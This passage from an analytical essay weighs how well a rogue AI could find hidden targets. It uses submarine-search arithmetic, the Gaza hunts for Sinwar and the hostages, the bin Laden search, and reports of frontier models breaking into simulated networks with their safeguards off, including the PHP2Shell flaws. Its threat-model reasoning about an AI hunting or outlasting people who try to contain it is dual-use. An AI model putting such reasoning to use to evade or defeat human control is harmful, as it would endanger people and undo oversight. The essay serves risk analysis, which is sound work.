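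| Active sonar (echoes) | 3.5–5 km in one set of Yellow Sea conditions | The submarine hears the searcher first |
| Magnetic sensors | About 1 km | The signal fades with the cube of distance |
| Electric-field sensors | Tens of metres | Natural noise drowns the signal |
| Lasers from space | Upper layers of the sea | Cloud, and any floating object of similar size |
| Radar from space | Traces of the wake on the surface | Works mainly on fast, shallow submarines |

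Sound is the most important signal for finding submarines because it travels furthest underwater. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which gives some idea of how hard it is for one quiet submarine to hear another. Passive sonar also gives only the direction of a noise, so a listener has to manoeuvre or compare several sensors to work out the distance.

Underwater sound conditions vary widely with season and direction. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, a small change of direction can weaken a sound by a further 20 to 30 decibels, or a factor of 100 to 1,000. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports simulations in which warming seas shorten the distance at which sonar can detect a submarine in most of the areas studied.

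Better instruments face similar limits. Some claim that quantum magnetometers could detect a submarine at 6 kilometres. Because a magnetic signal fades with the cube of distance, they would have to detect a signal 216 times weaker than at 1 kilometre. Stefanick notes that decoys could easily deceive such a sensitive device.

### How long a search at sea takes

Stefanick also works through an example in which five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the seas where either Russia or China would probably keep them. Ten attack submarines hunt them, travelling at 10 kilometres an hour and detecting everything within 10 kilometres on either side. Each hunter sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, or 4,800 a day. If the missile submarines stay still, the hunters cover the whole area and find all five in 63 days.

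Moving targets can slip into water that a hunter has already searched. The chance of finding one by day t is then about

1 − e^(−t/63)

which reaches 95% only after about 180 days. Even then the chance of having found all five is 0.95^5, or 77%. After 60 days it is only about 10%. These figures are generous to the hunters, who raise no false alarms, face no opposition and know in advance which part of the sea each submarine is in.

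American missile submarines use an area about ten times as large, so the same search would take about five years to reach a 95% chance of finding each one. A persistent AI could search for that long, but it might not need to, because submarines have to return to port for food and a searcher watching the ports could follow them out. Submarines are very good at surviving a war lasting a few months, but their survival in a campaign of many years would depend on how well their harbours are protected.

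A long search also exposes the searcher to detection, because the defenders can place sensors on the seabed and the searcher risks passing one each day. If the searcher is three times as likely to pass a sensor as to find the submarine on any given day, the defenders will detect the searcher before it finds the submarine in three cases out of four. According to the persistence premise, more time helps the searcher, but that may not be true in defended waters.

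Stefanick considers using underwater drones to track submarines in a relay, with one drone following a submarine until another takes over. If the drones can communicate secretly over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. He calls this impractical, which is true for any present navy. An AI with the robot industry imagined in AI 2027 could build that many drones, but it would still have to make them quiet, keep them powered and stop submarines from detecting their messages. Stefanick doubts that the messages could be kept secret over 10 kilometres.

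### Will AI make the oceans transparent?

The most influential claim that submarines will no longer be able to hide comes from the Australian National University. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, concluded that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. They imagined a dense network of sensors in space, in the air, on the surface and under water, feeding a detailed computer model of the sea. Anything that did not fit the model might be a submarine. Besides sound, the sensors would look for magnetic, gravitational, chemical and biological traces. ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s* adds that nuclear submarines unavoidably emit radiation.

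The conclusion rests mainly on expert judgement. At a 2019 workshop, the group listed the relevant areas of science and technology and estimated how strongly progress in each would affect the others. They put the chance that a working sensor network would make the oceans transparent at 90%, and the chance that good counter-detection technology would keep them opaque at 75%. Software then combined these estimates with opinions drawn from a sample of papers. Nine of the model's ten factors push towards transparency, and only counter-detection pushes against it. This is a reasonable way to organise opinions about the 2050s, but it does not test whether any of the sensors will work.

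Their definition of transparency is also weak, because it requires only that sensors can detect large anomalous objects in the water, which is the first step toward a strike. The group describes the sea as vast, homogeneous and static relative to a submarine, which is hard to reconcile with the measurements from the South China Sea.

Other forecasts are bolder. The UK Defence Journal carried a prediction that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar, with AI directing the search instead of assisting it. Asia Times reports a similar forecast by a researcher named Stupples, along with doubts from Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Chinese articles have claimed that such systems could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Black and Kaushal reply that this would take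 many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how each target sounds.

The most recent academic review supports the sceptics. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. He considers this gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

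A far more capable AI would presumably get more out of each recording than present software does, and it might combine weak clues that nobody has thought to combine. Stefanick gives two reasons to expect a limit. Published AI detectors still get worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and tracking theory shows that once false alarms become dense enough, a tracker can fail even with unlimited computing power. The second reason is stronger because it does not depend on how good present software is. But the threshold depends on the sensors, and an AI that could build and place better ones could change it.

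### Decoys and the case for the hider

AI also helps whoever is hiding. Edward Geist of RAND argues in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could make war more confusing, because the same techniques that recognise patterns can be used to fake them. He and Marjory Blumenthal had earlier suggested that military deception might be AI's "killer app".

Imitating a submarine is already cheap. A decoy can play a recording of a real one, and in shallow water distant sounds lose many of the details that would expose the decoy. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 kilometres. Suppose five submarines go to sea with 20 indistinguishable decoys, and the enemy has enough ships to follow ten of the 25. If the enemy picks at random, it has about a 0.5% chance of following all five submarines. Stefanick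 expects AI to improve such decoys but not transform them, since recordings already work well. He also thinks new sensors favour the defender, who can install them close to home and train software on years of data from the same stretch of water.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani apply this kind of reasoning to nuclear deterrence as a whole. Their 2025 article in Foreign Affairs considers whether AI could remove a country's ability to retaliate by finding its weapons, disabling its command systems or intercepting its missiles. They think retaliatory forces may well survive, because an attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying everything in a strike that nobody can rehearse, while the other side kept adapting. According to Rodriguez's summary of their 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours about the article, they also believe that a state that did acquire these abilities could coerce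 and dominate its rivals.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues by contrast that a large lead in AI could undermine deterrence. Much of the disagreement is about the size of the gap. If both sides have similar AI, the side hiding its weapons can improve its deception as the other improves its search. In discussions of a rogue AI, the usual assumption is that people have nothing comparable. Defenders could then rely only on things that take little intelligence to use, such as deep water, tunnels and large numbers of decoys.

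A rogue AI might also be harder to deter. Leaders hesitate to attack when there is a 1% chance of retaliation, because retaliation would destroy their cities. An AI with copies spread over several continents might accept that risk, or a much higher one, unless the surviving missiles could destroy something it needed.

### When the searcher can read the hider's messages

All these defences work less well if the searcher can get into the hider's communications. In Stefanick's example, the hunters know that each submarine is somewhere in a particular area of 600,000 square kilometres. If stolen orders narrowed this to 10,000 square kilometres, one hunter could sweep the area in about two days and would have a 95% chance of finding a moving submarine there in a little over six days. A stolen list of decoys would be equally damaging, since decoys protect only as long as the enemy does not know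 which weapons are decoys.

Missile submarines are unusually hard to find this way. On patrol they mostly listen and avoid transmitting, so someone who breaks into systems on shore may learn the general patrol area but not the position. Russian experts writing for the Carnegie Moscow Center (2017) judged that the command systems of strategic nuclear forces were probably not vulnerable to cyber attack, because they are isolated and highly protected. They warned, however, that secrecy made it impossible to be specific. Their judgement also predates AI systems that can find software flaws by themselves, though this ability is of little use against an isolated system unless a person carries something in or out.

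An intruder could do harm without finding a missile submarine. The submarine deters attack only if it can receive orders, so blocking them might be enough. Countries have planned for losing contact with their submarines as well as for attack. Each British missile submarine, for example, carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists.

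Launchers on land are more exposed. Their crews need fuel, food, spare parts and permission to use roads, and each of these leaves records on ordinary computers. An AI that could read those records would not have to wait for a satellite to pass. The defenders could plant false records, but only if they suspected the intrusion. The AI would then need its sensors again to find out which records were true.

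Some reasons for expecting hidden forces to survive are therefore stronger than others. Sea water weakens signals no matter who is listening, but deception works only while the hider can keep a secret, and an AI inside the hider's networks could remove that protection from many units at once.

### What is getting easier to find

Fixed sites are the easiest targets to find, and more accurate weapons have made them easier to destroy. Mobile launchers are becoming easier to find when they move, especially where the enemy controls the sky, though a launcher in a tunnel may be no more visible than it was in 1991. Surface ships and submarines in port have lost most of their ability to hide, but quiet submarines in deep water are still almost as hard to find as before. The evidence up to 2026 gives no good reason to expect that to change within the next couple of decades, unless somebody builds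 sensors on a scale no navy has attempted.

This ordering does not especially help people trying to contain an AI, or the AI itself. Their command posts, power stations and repair depots are mostly fixed, and a submarine can threaten a data centre but cannot search a network for copies of the AI. Large data centres also stay in one place, draw power through visible lines and give off heat that satellites can detect, so people would have far less trouble finding them than the coalition had with the Scuds.

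## Finding hidden people: the search in Gaza

A person is much smaller than a missile launcher and can hide among other people. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled the Gaza Strip, and its allies attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 captives. Israel spent more than two years looking for the captives and for the Hamas leaders behind the attack. Gaza covers about 365 square kilometres, roughly a twelve-hundredth of the area of Iraq, and Israel had kept it under close surveillance for years. A searcher is unlikely to get much better conditions than these in practice.

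### What the searchers had

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes an Israeli system that tracked more than a million mobile phones, roughly the number of active subscriptions in Gaza. It showed their movements on a map divided into 620 blocks, averaging about 0.6 square kilometres each. Such a map can show that a neighbourhood has emptied, but not which cellar somebody is in. The system estimated positions from nearby phone masts, which is imprecise, and it would have become less accurate as people lost the electricity to charge their phones.

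The United States helped Israel search for Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, with radar that can map tunnels through the ground, a CIA task force, and attempts to intercept his messages. The Star's *Inside Israel’s hunt for the elusive Hamas leader* (2024), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Sinwar still used phones in the first weeks of the war. Spy agencies listened to some of the calls but could not work out where he was. When Gaza ran short of fuel, Israel's defence minister argued for new deliveries to keep the phone networks running so that the eavesdropping could continue. An AI that searched through other people's phones and cameras would face the same choice, because cutting off a city's power would also disable most of its sensors there.

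Israel also bought a great deal of computing. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) found in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that by March 2024 the military was using AI from Microsoft and OpenAI nearly 200 times as much as before the attack. The military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which analysts could then search and compare with its own targeting systems.

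### Software that suggested targets

The best-known of these systems, Lavender, reportedly scores Gaza's residents by how likely they seem to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender, or a closely related tool, starts with people the military already suspects and looks for others who resemble them. Being in a chat group with a suspect or changing phones often might raise someone's score. Another tool, The Gospel, lists buildings to attack. A third, "Where's Daddy?", alerts operators when a marked person's phone reaches a particular place, often the family home.

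Accounts of the targeting systems' accuracy conflict. Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) cites reported figures of 37,000 potential targets and a 10% error rate. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

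The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It told Mednick and colleagues that AI tools produced targets faster without losing accuracy. But one intelligence officer told them he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders could not fully check the claims without access to the systems.

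None of these accounts gives the share of real Hamas members that the software missed, the figure that would matter most to someone in hiding. Lavender identifies suspected members, but the searchers already knew who Sinwar was. They needed to know where he was, and a tool that follows phones cannot find someone who has stopped using one.

### The hunt for Yahya Sinwar

Sinwar evaded the search for 375 days. The fullest account is in *Tunnel networks, intelligence failures, and military precision* (Ilnai, 2025), which draws on military and intelligence sources. Sinwar seldom communicated electronically and relied on trusted couriers. Accounts still differ about where he hid at first. Ilnai places him under his home city of Khan Younis from the first day, whereas The Star's article places him under Gaza City for the first few weeks.

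Israeli troops entered Khan Younis on 1 December 2023 and were in the tunnels within eight hours. They had expected the leaders to be 60 to 70 metres down, but the hiding places were about 15 metres deep. Almost all the tunnels were connected, and Hamas fighters retreated from section to section, blowing up the passages behind them.

After a month of this, intelligence officers identified 17 shafts from which they could control the area where they thought Sinwar was. Troops found 14, but any one of the other three could have given him a way out. One of those three was beneath a house that soldiers searched and then left, while Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas' military wing, hid below and could hear their footsteps. By the time another team reached the hideout through the tunnels, both men had escaped, disguised as women. The Israeli commander said the coffee was still hot, although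 officials quoted in The Star thought Sinwar had left days before the raid of 31 January.

Around May 2024 Sinwar reached Rafah, further south. The army there eventually stopped chasing people through the tunnels and began destroying the tunnels with bulldozers and explosives, which forced Hamas fighters to the surface. At the end of August, captors murdered six hostages in a tunnel as troops approached, and forensic traces showed that Sinwar had been there shortly before. The army then prepared to move its main force elsewhere, but Shin Bet, Israel's domestic intelligence service, insisted on keeping some troops in the neighbourhood in case he was still there.

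On the morning of 16 October 2024, a soldier at a guard post saw someone in black run into a building 300 metres away. Trackers found a fresh shoe print inside. That afternoon the troops fought a small group of men, and tanks shelled a house where one of them had taken refuge. Soldiers realised the body was Sinwar's only when they examined it the next day. BBC's *How Israel found and killed Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar* calls this a chance encounter, and quotes the military's spokesman as saying that the troops "didn't know he was there".

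Ilnai objects that the story of a lucky patrol leaves out the months spent narrowing the search and demolishing the tunnels. This seems right, but the sensors led the army only to a neighbourhood, and finding the man still took a soldier who happened to be looking in the right direction.

The earlier arithmetic assumed that a hideout faces the same chance of discovery every day. Sinwar's chance of being found was probably very low while he stayed in intact tunnels, and rose as the army destroyed them. Persistence worked mainly by eliminating hiding places, which took thousands of soldiers and heavy machinery. A rogue AI would need robots or human helpers to do the same.

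Habits also affected how easily someone could be found. Officials told The New York Times that Deif was less disciplined than Sinwar and came above ground far more often. Bergman and Kingsley report that Israel had watched a villa for weeks because one of Deif's lieutenants was staying there, but waited to strike until Deif himself seemed to have arrived. The attack on 13 July 2024 killed both men and dozens of people nearby.

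### The hostages

The hostages' captors hid them with some care, scattering them over a wide area and moving them often. About 2,100 people served in the command that Israel set up to find them. According to Ynet's *From 3,100 missing to final closure*, the command first had to establish who was missing. The initial list of 3,100 names shrank to about 300 within two weeks, but the command could not be sure who had been abducted until December 2024.

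Israel Hayom's *The hostage detectives step out of the shadow* (2026) describes how the analysts combined security-camera recordings, footage seized from Hamas, interrogations and intercepted signals. In one case they worked out which vehicles had left a kibbutz for Gaza, and recognised a hostage in blurry video by a distinctive piece of clothing. Months later, soldiers searched a house the trail had led to and found his remains in the yard. The analysts could often name the tunnel or building where a living hostage was, but "never had a precise location of all of them".

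There were 255 hostages, including four people whom Hamas had held since before the war, and 168 came back alive. Special operations rescued only eight of them, including a man whose guards had fled. Captors released the other 160, mostly under ceasefire deals. The number of rescues understates how many hostages Israel had located, because commanders cancelled several operations that seemed too likely to get the hostages killed. Other rescues failed because the hostage was not where the analysts expected.

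Some hostages died because the searchers did not know where they were. In November 2023 an airstrike on an underground command centre killed a Hamas general, Ahmed al-Ghandour. A month later soldiers found the bodies of three hostages at the site. *War in Gaza led to deaths of more than 3 dozen hostages* (Odenheimer, Bergman and Sobelman, 2025) reports that 41 hostages had been killed in captivity by March 2025. Captors executed seven as troops drew near, Israeli airstrikes killed four, and soldiers shot three whom they mistook for militants. One died in crossfire, and the circumstances of the other 26 deaths remained unclear.

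Israel recovered the last remains, those of the police officer Ran Gvili, on 26 January 2026 (Chancellor and Blum, 2026, *Israel returns remains of last Gaza hostage Ran Gvili*). He had been missing for 842 days. Neither Hamas nor Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the group that took his body, could say where it was. Reading every message in Gaza would not have revealed the location, because nobody there knew it. Analysts reasoned that he might have been buried among unidentified dead, and eventually settled on one section of a cemetery. GBH (2026) reports that the team had to exhume other bodies before it could identify his.

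### What Israel held back from doing

Israel sometimes held back from striking the people it was hunting for fear of harming hostages. The Times of Israel, citing a television report, says that Israeli intelligence long tracked Yahya Sinwar's brother Muhammad but repeatedly ruled out strikes because he kept hostages around him. Israel struck on 13 May 2025, when he had apparently moved without them. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel had a chance to eliminate Sinwar* relays a similar claim about Yahya. Ilnai's sources dispute it, saying they had no definite evidence that Yahya ever surrounded himself with hostages, who might have overheard him and later reported it.

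This restraint had limits. By February 2025 more than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon, according to their health ministries, and the war had devastated nearly 70% of Gaza's buildings. The air force could strike where it had no clear sign of a hostage, as it did in the attack on al-Ghandour.

A rogue AI that cared about neither hostages nor bystanders could have attacked Muhammad Sinwar at the first opportunity. That indifference would have helped it less against his brother, because for most of the year nobody knew where he was. The AI could have destroyed whole districts, but killing people indiscriminately also destroys information. The hostage analysts worried about killing the last person who knew where a body was, and sometimes had to decide whether to spare a fighter who might lead them to a captive.

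### The search for Osama bin Laden

The United States took nearly ten years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to find Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. The White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials*, held on the night of his death, describes the search. Detainees gave the nickname of a courier whom bin Laden trusted. The CIA learned the courier's real name only in about 2007, and by about 2009 it knew roughly where in Pakistan he and his brother operated. According to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum, an intercepted phone call exposed the courier in 2010, and agents followed his jeep to a compound in Abbottabad.

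The compound had walls up to 18 feet high and no telephone or internet connection, and its residents burned their rubbish. These precautions limited what outsiders could detect, but they also made the house conspicuous, since it was worth about $1 million and its owners had no visible income. Avoiding electronics works best where many other people do without them. An AI that monitored a whole city could look for houses that gave off unusually few signals.

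American forces killed bin Laden on 2 May 2011. The CIA's *Minutes and Years* describes letters from the compound in which he called the brothers who sheltered him "exhausted". They had hidden him for eight years and wanted to stop, and he had agreed to move by September 2011. The CIA did not know this when it was deciding whether to act. If it had waited a few more months, it might have lost the trail, though to move he would also have had to trust new people with the secret.

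### What people in hiding give up

Bin Laden kept directing al-Qaeda through his courier, who eventually led the Americans to him. Sinwar also had to communicate while in hiding, which was harder because he was running a war. At first he answered messages within days, but his replies slowed as the hunt went on. In early 2024 he fell silent, and the ceasefire talks stopped because nobody else could approve a deal.

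Suppose each courier's journey has a 0.5% chance of leading a searcher to the hideout. A leader who sends one courier a week has a 23% chance of being discovered within a year, and one who sends a courier every day has an 84% chance. Sending no messages is safer, but then the leader cannot lead. Hamas partly solved this problem by depending less on its leader. Al-Mughrabi and Rose report in *Hamas remains potent threat to Israel despite muted response to strikes* that the group moved to a leadership council and used human messengers after Sinwar's death, and that it could still fight and govern in March 2025.

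Like the isolated communities in extinction scenarios, people hiding from a rogue AI might survive for months or years without being able to stop it. Shutting down data centres in several countries would take fast, detailed coordination, which people in hiding give up first. They might also have fewer places to hide than Hamas, which had spent years digging hundreds of miles of tunnels before the search began.

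The searchers in both cases were people, and those in Gaza had the tools of 2023 to 2025. A much more capable AI could probably have saved much of the time they spent matching faces, vehicles and names, perhaps including some of the years between learning the courier's nickname and finding his house. It would have helped less at the house in Khan Younis, where soldiers were already standing above Sinwar but could not find the way down.

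## Finding weak points in software: the PHP flaws and test networks of 2026

Yahya Sinwar became much harder to find once he stopped using a phone. A web server can't hide that way, because it has to respond to requests from strangers, and each response confirms that it is there. It is harder for an intruder to find a flaw, meaning a mistake in a program or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. Flaws are the targets a rogue AI would search for in a computer network.

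Searching the internet for machines that might have a particular flaw takes little time. The internet's older address system, which most websites still use, has about 4.3 billion addresses. A program that contacts a million of them a second can contact them all in about 72 minutes. Many of the servers' replies also include the name of the software they run.

Software also comes in identical copies, so a flaw found in a popular program is present on every machine that runs the same version, perhaps millions of them. If many hideouts used the same model of radio, a flaw in it could reveal them all at once, and computers commonly share software in this way.

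Software also allows less delay between finding a target and attacking it. A missile launcher can drive away before the aircraft arrives, but a program that finds a usable flaw can exploit it within a second. Unlike an army protecting its bunkers, software defenders can publish a patch that removes the flaw from every machine whose owner installs it.

### Three test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models break into networks by having them attack simulated ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026. The simulated network, The Last Ones, imitated that of a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimated that people would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts,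 and averaged 22 steps. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which included industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part rather than in those systems.

A month later, a newer version of the same model did better on both, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of the networks, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the ability was not limited to one company's models.

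AISI spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The designers had put a weak path in each of the earlier networks for a model to find, but they put none in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found ways through that nobody had intended.

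| Results published | Model | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
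| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At $168 each, attempts on 10,000 such networks would cost about $1.7 million, which a criminal gang could afford.

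Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence about Zero Energy, but they are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Because all twelve come from one network, they do not show how much the rate would vary between companies, and twelve more runs on Zero Energy would not show this either.

### What the test conditions leave out

AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse to help with attacks, so an ordinary customer would probably get much less help from GPT-6.2 Astra than AISI did. But switching them off is the right way to test what a rogue AI could do, because an AI working against its developers would have no reason to refuse, and neither would a stolen copy whose new owner had trained the refusals away.

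The lack of active defenders matters more. Nobody was watching Zero Energy for intruders or trying to throw them out, and in the April tests a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. If a real security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and expelling an intruder, an attack that takes 42.6 hours would finish undisturbed only about 1% of the time. One that takes 15.4 hours would succeed 20% of the time, and one as quick as the fastest run 57%. The 10% is invented, and a model that knew people were watching would presumably work more carefully and slowly. But on these figures, the step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would multiply the chance of success by almost 18, even though it looks like a modest saving of time and money in a network without active defenders.

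Defenders can also make persistence less useful. Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its attempts in April, and at that rate five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. An intruder can start again after each failure if nobody is watching the network, but defenders who are watching may learn from the first failure what to look for and which weakness to close.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other important condition, a setup error that gave the model a head start. A real intruder has to get its first foothold by itself. The tests are therefore better evidence of what these models can do once they are inside a network than of whether they can get in. In April, AISI similarly limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to cases where the attacker already had access.

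OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, and AISI thinks the results support that. The label applies to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Zero Energy fits the second description better, though it was a simulation. Getting into a real network might require a flaw in a program that thousands of companies leave open to the internet, and researchers announced two such flaws in October 2026.

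### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could see how to exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) adds that the team maintaining PHP was small.

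In 2026 researchers at Calif returned to the problem using AI and developed working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. The two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, were more than ten years old and would let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and they agreed to keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready.

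Knowledge of the PHP flaws got out before the fix was released. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to use them on 17 October, four days before the fix. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, reports that the first suspicious request reached the company's honeypots, which are decoy servers for observing attackers, about 16 hours before the fix.

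The Foundation released corrected versions on 21 October. Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that security agencies told organisations to install them at once or take their systems offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). InfoQ describes many operators spending the day trying to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version, and how to tell whether it had installed.

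*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity soon after the release, but OffSeq's honeypots recorded requests from only nine addresses in 48 hours, and one address sent 269 of those requests. The honeypots could record attempts but could not be broken into.

About a week after the fix, the computer security writer Adrian Sanabria reported evidence that attacks had worked against honeypots, but he had seen no evidence of a breach at any real organisation. As far as he could tell, none of the public exploits worked, although Kelly had described one as working. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working exploits that they had kept private. On 30 October Whittaker wrote that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. The headline on Ferreira's article of 4 November describes the exploit as ravaging servers, which seems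 inconsistent with both accounts.

The repairs went on for weeks. A third flaw turned up within days, and Fadilpašić reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026) that it would not get an emergency fix. On 19 November the Foundation corrected seven more critical flaws, one of which Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces to an incomplete correction in October. Four days later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described another flaw that reopened the original route. Programmers working under pressure may easily close one way of reaching a fault and overlook another.

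By December Irei was asking whether the episode had been an emergency or mass hysteria. Sanabria had said in October that everyone had been lucky, because the flaws were very difficult to exploit. If that is right, defenders had time to install the fix mainly because most attackers lacked the skill to move faster. That is little comfort against a rogue AI, because one as good at this work as Calif and its AI tools would not have needed the leak and would not have told the PHP Foundation what it had found.

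### What defenders can do

Software owners can look for flaws before anyone else does, and they have the source code and no need to hide. During a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search a test version of their own research platform for mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics thought the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of tests.

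Searches like these have led developers to fix a very large number of flaws. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says that large companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

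A fix protects only the machines that receive it, and many never do. Suppose a flaw exists on a million machines. Owners of 900,000 install the fix at a rate that halves the number left unfixed in that group every three days, and the other 100,000 machines never get it. About 280,000 machines are still vulnerable after a week and about 101,000 after a month, and the number hardly changes after that. The neglected machines soon make up nearly all that remain, like the well-hidden half of the hideouts in the earlier example, except that these are the easy ones to attack.

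Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026) singles out sites on PHP 8.1 and older as the hardest to fix. OffSeq lists fixes for versions back to 7.4, but the flaws go back to 5.4. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and company equipment whose owners may not know it is there. He considers these low risk as long as people keep them away from untrusted networks. That is sensible advice for the first week of an emergency, but it assumes the attacker is still outside the network. The models in AISI's tests started inside, where a forgotten storage device is another possible target.

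Owners also have good reasons to be slow. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explains them in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds and usually loses little when it fails. Defenders have to change the live systems they are protecting, often without a clear sign that the change worked, and a bad fix can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack would. Somebody therefore has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon concludes that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised patching within hours, which leaves little time to weigh each change.

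Disconnecting a machine is cruder but much more dependable, because an attacker on the internet cannot exploit a flaw on a server it cannot reach. The BBC can turn some readers away for a few hours without serious harm, but a hospital or an electricity grid may not be able to stop at all, and some of the most neglected equipment is in places like these. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames years of "tech on the cheap". People trying to contain a rogue AI would also be unable to coordinate over any network they disconnected.

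### Has the balance shifted yet?

Until the autumn of 2026, the surge in newly discovered flaws had not led to a comparable surge in attacks, as Martin reported in September and again at the start of November. But on 24 November the NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

These reports conflict less than they appear to. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks was new. Attackers were using cheap AI tools to exploit familiar mistakes faster and more persistently, and had apparently not needed anything better. Most of the AI models that reached real systems during security tests over the summer also seem to have needed nothing better, as they mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. So far, then, there is more evidence about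 neglected networks than about well-kept ones.

### When both sides have the same model

AISI found in April that Mythos Preview got further the more computing it was allowed to use, up to the limit of the test. The writer Drew Breunig concluded from this that, if both sides have the same model, a system is secure only when its defenders have spent more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them (reported in Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*).

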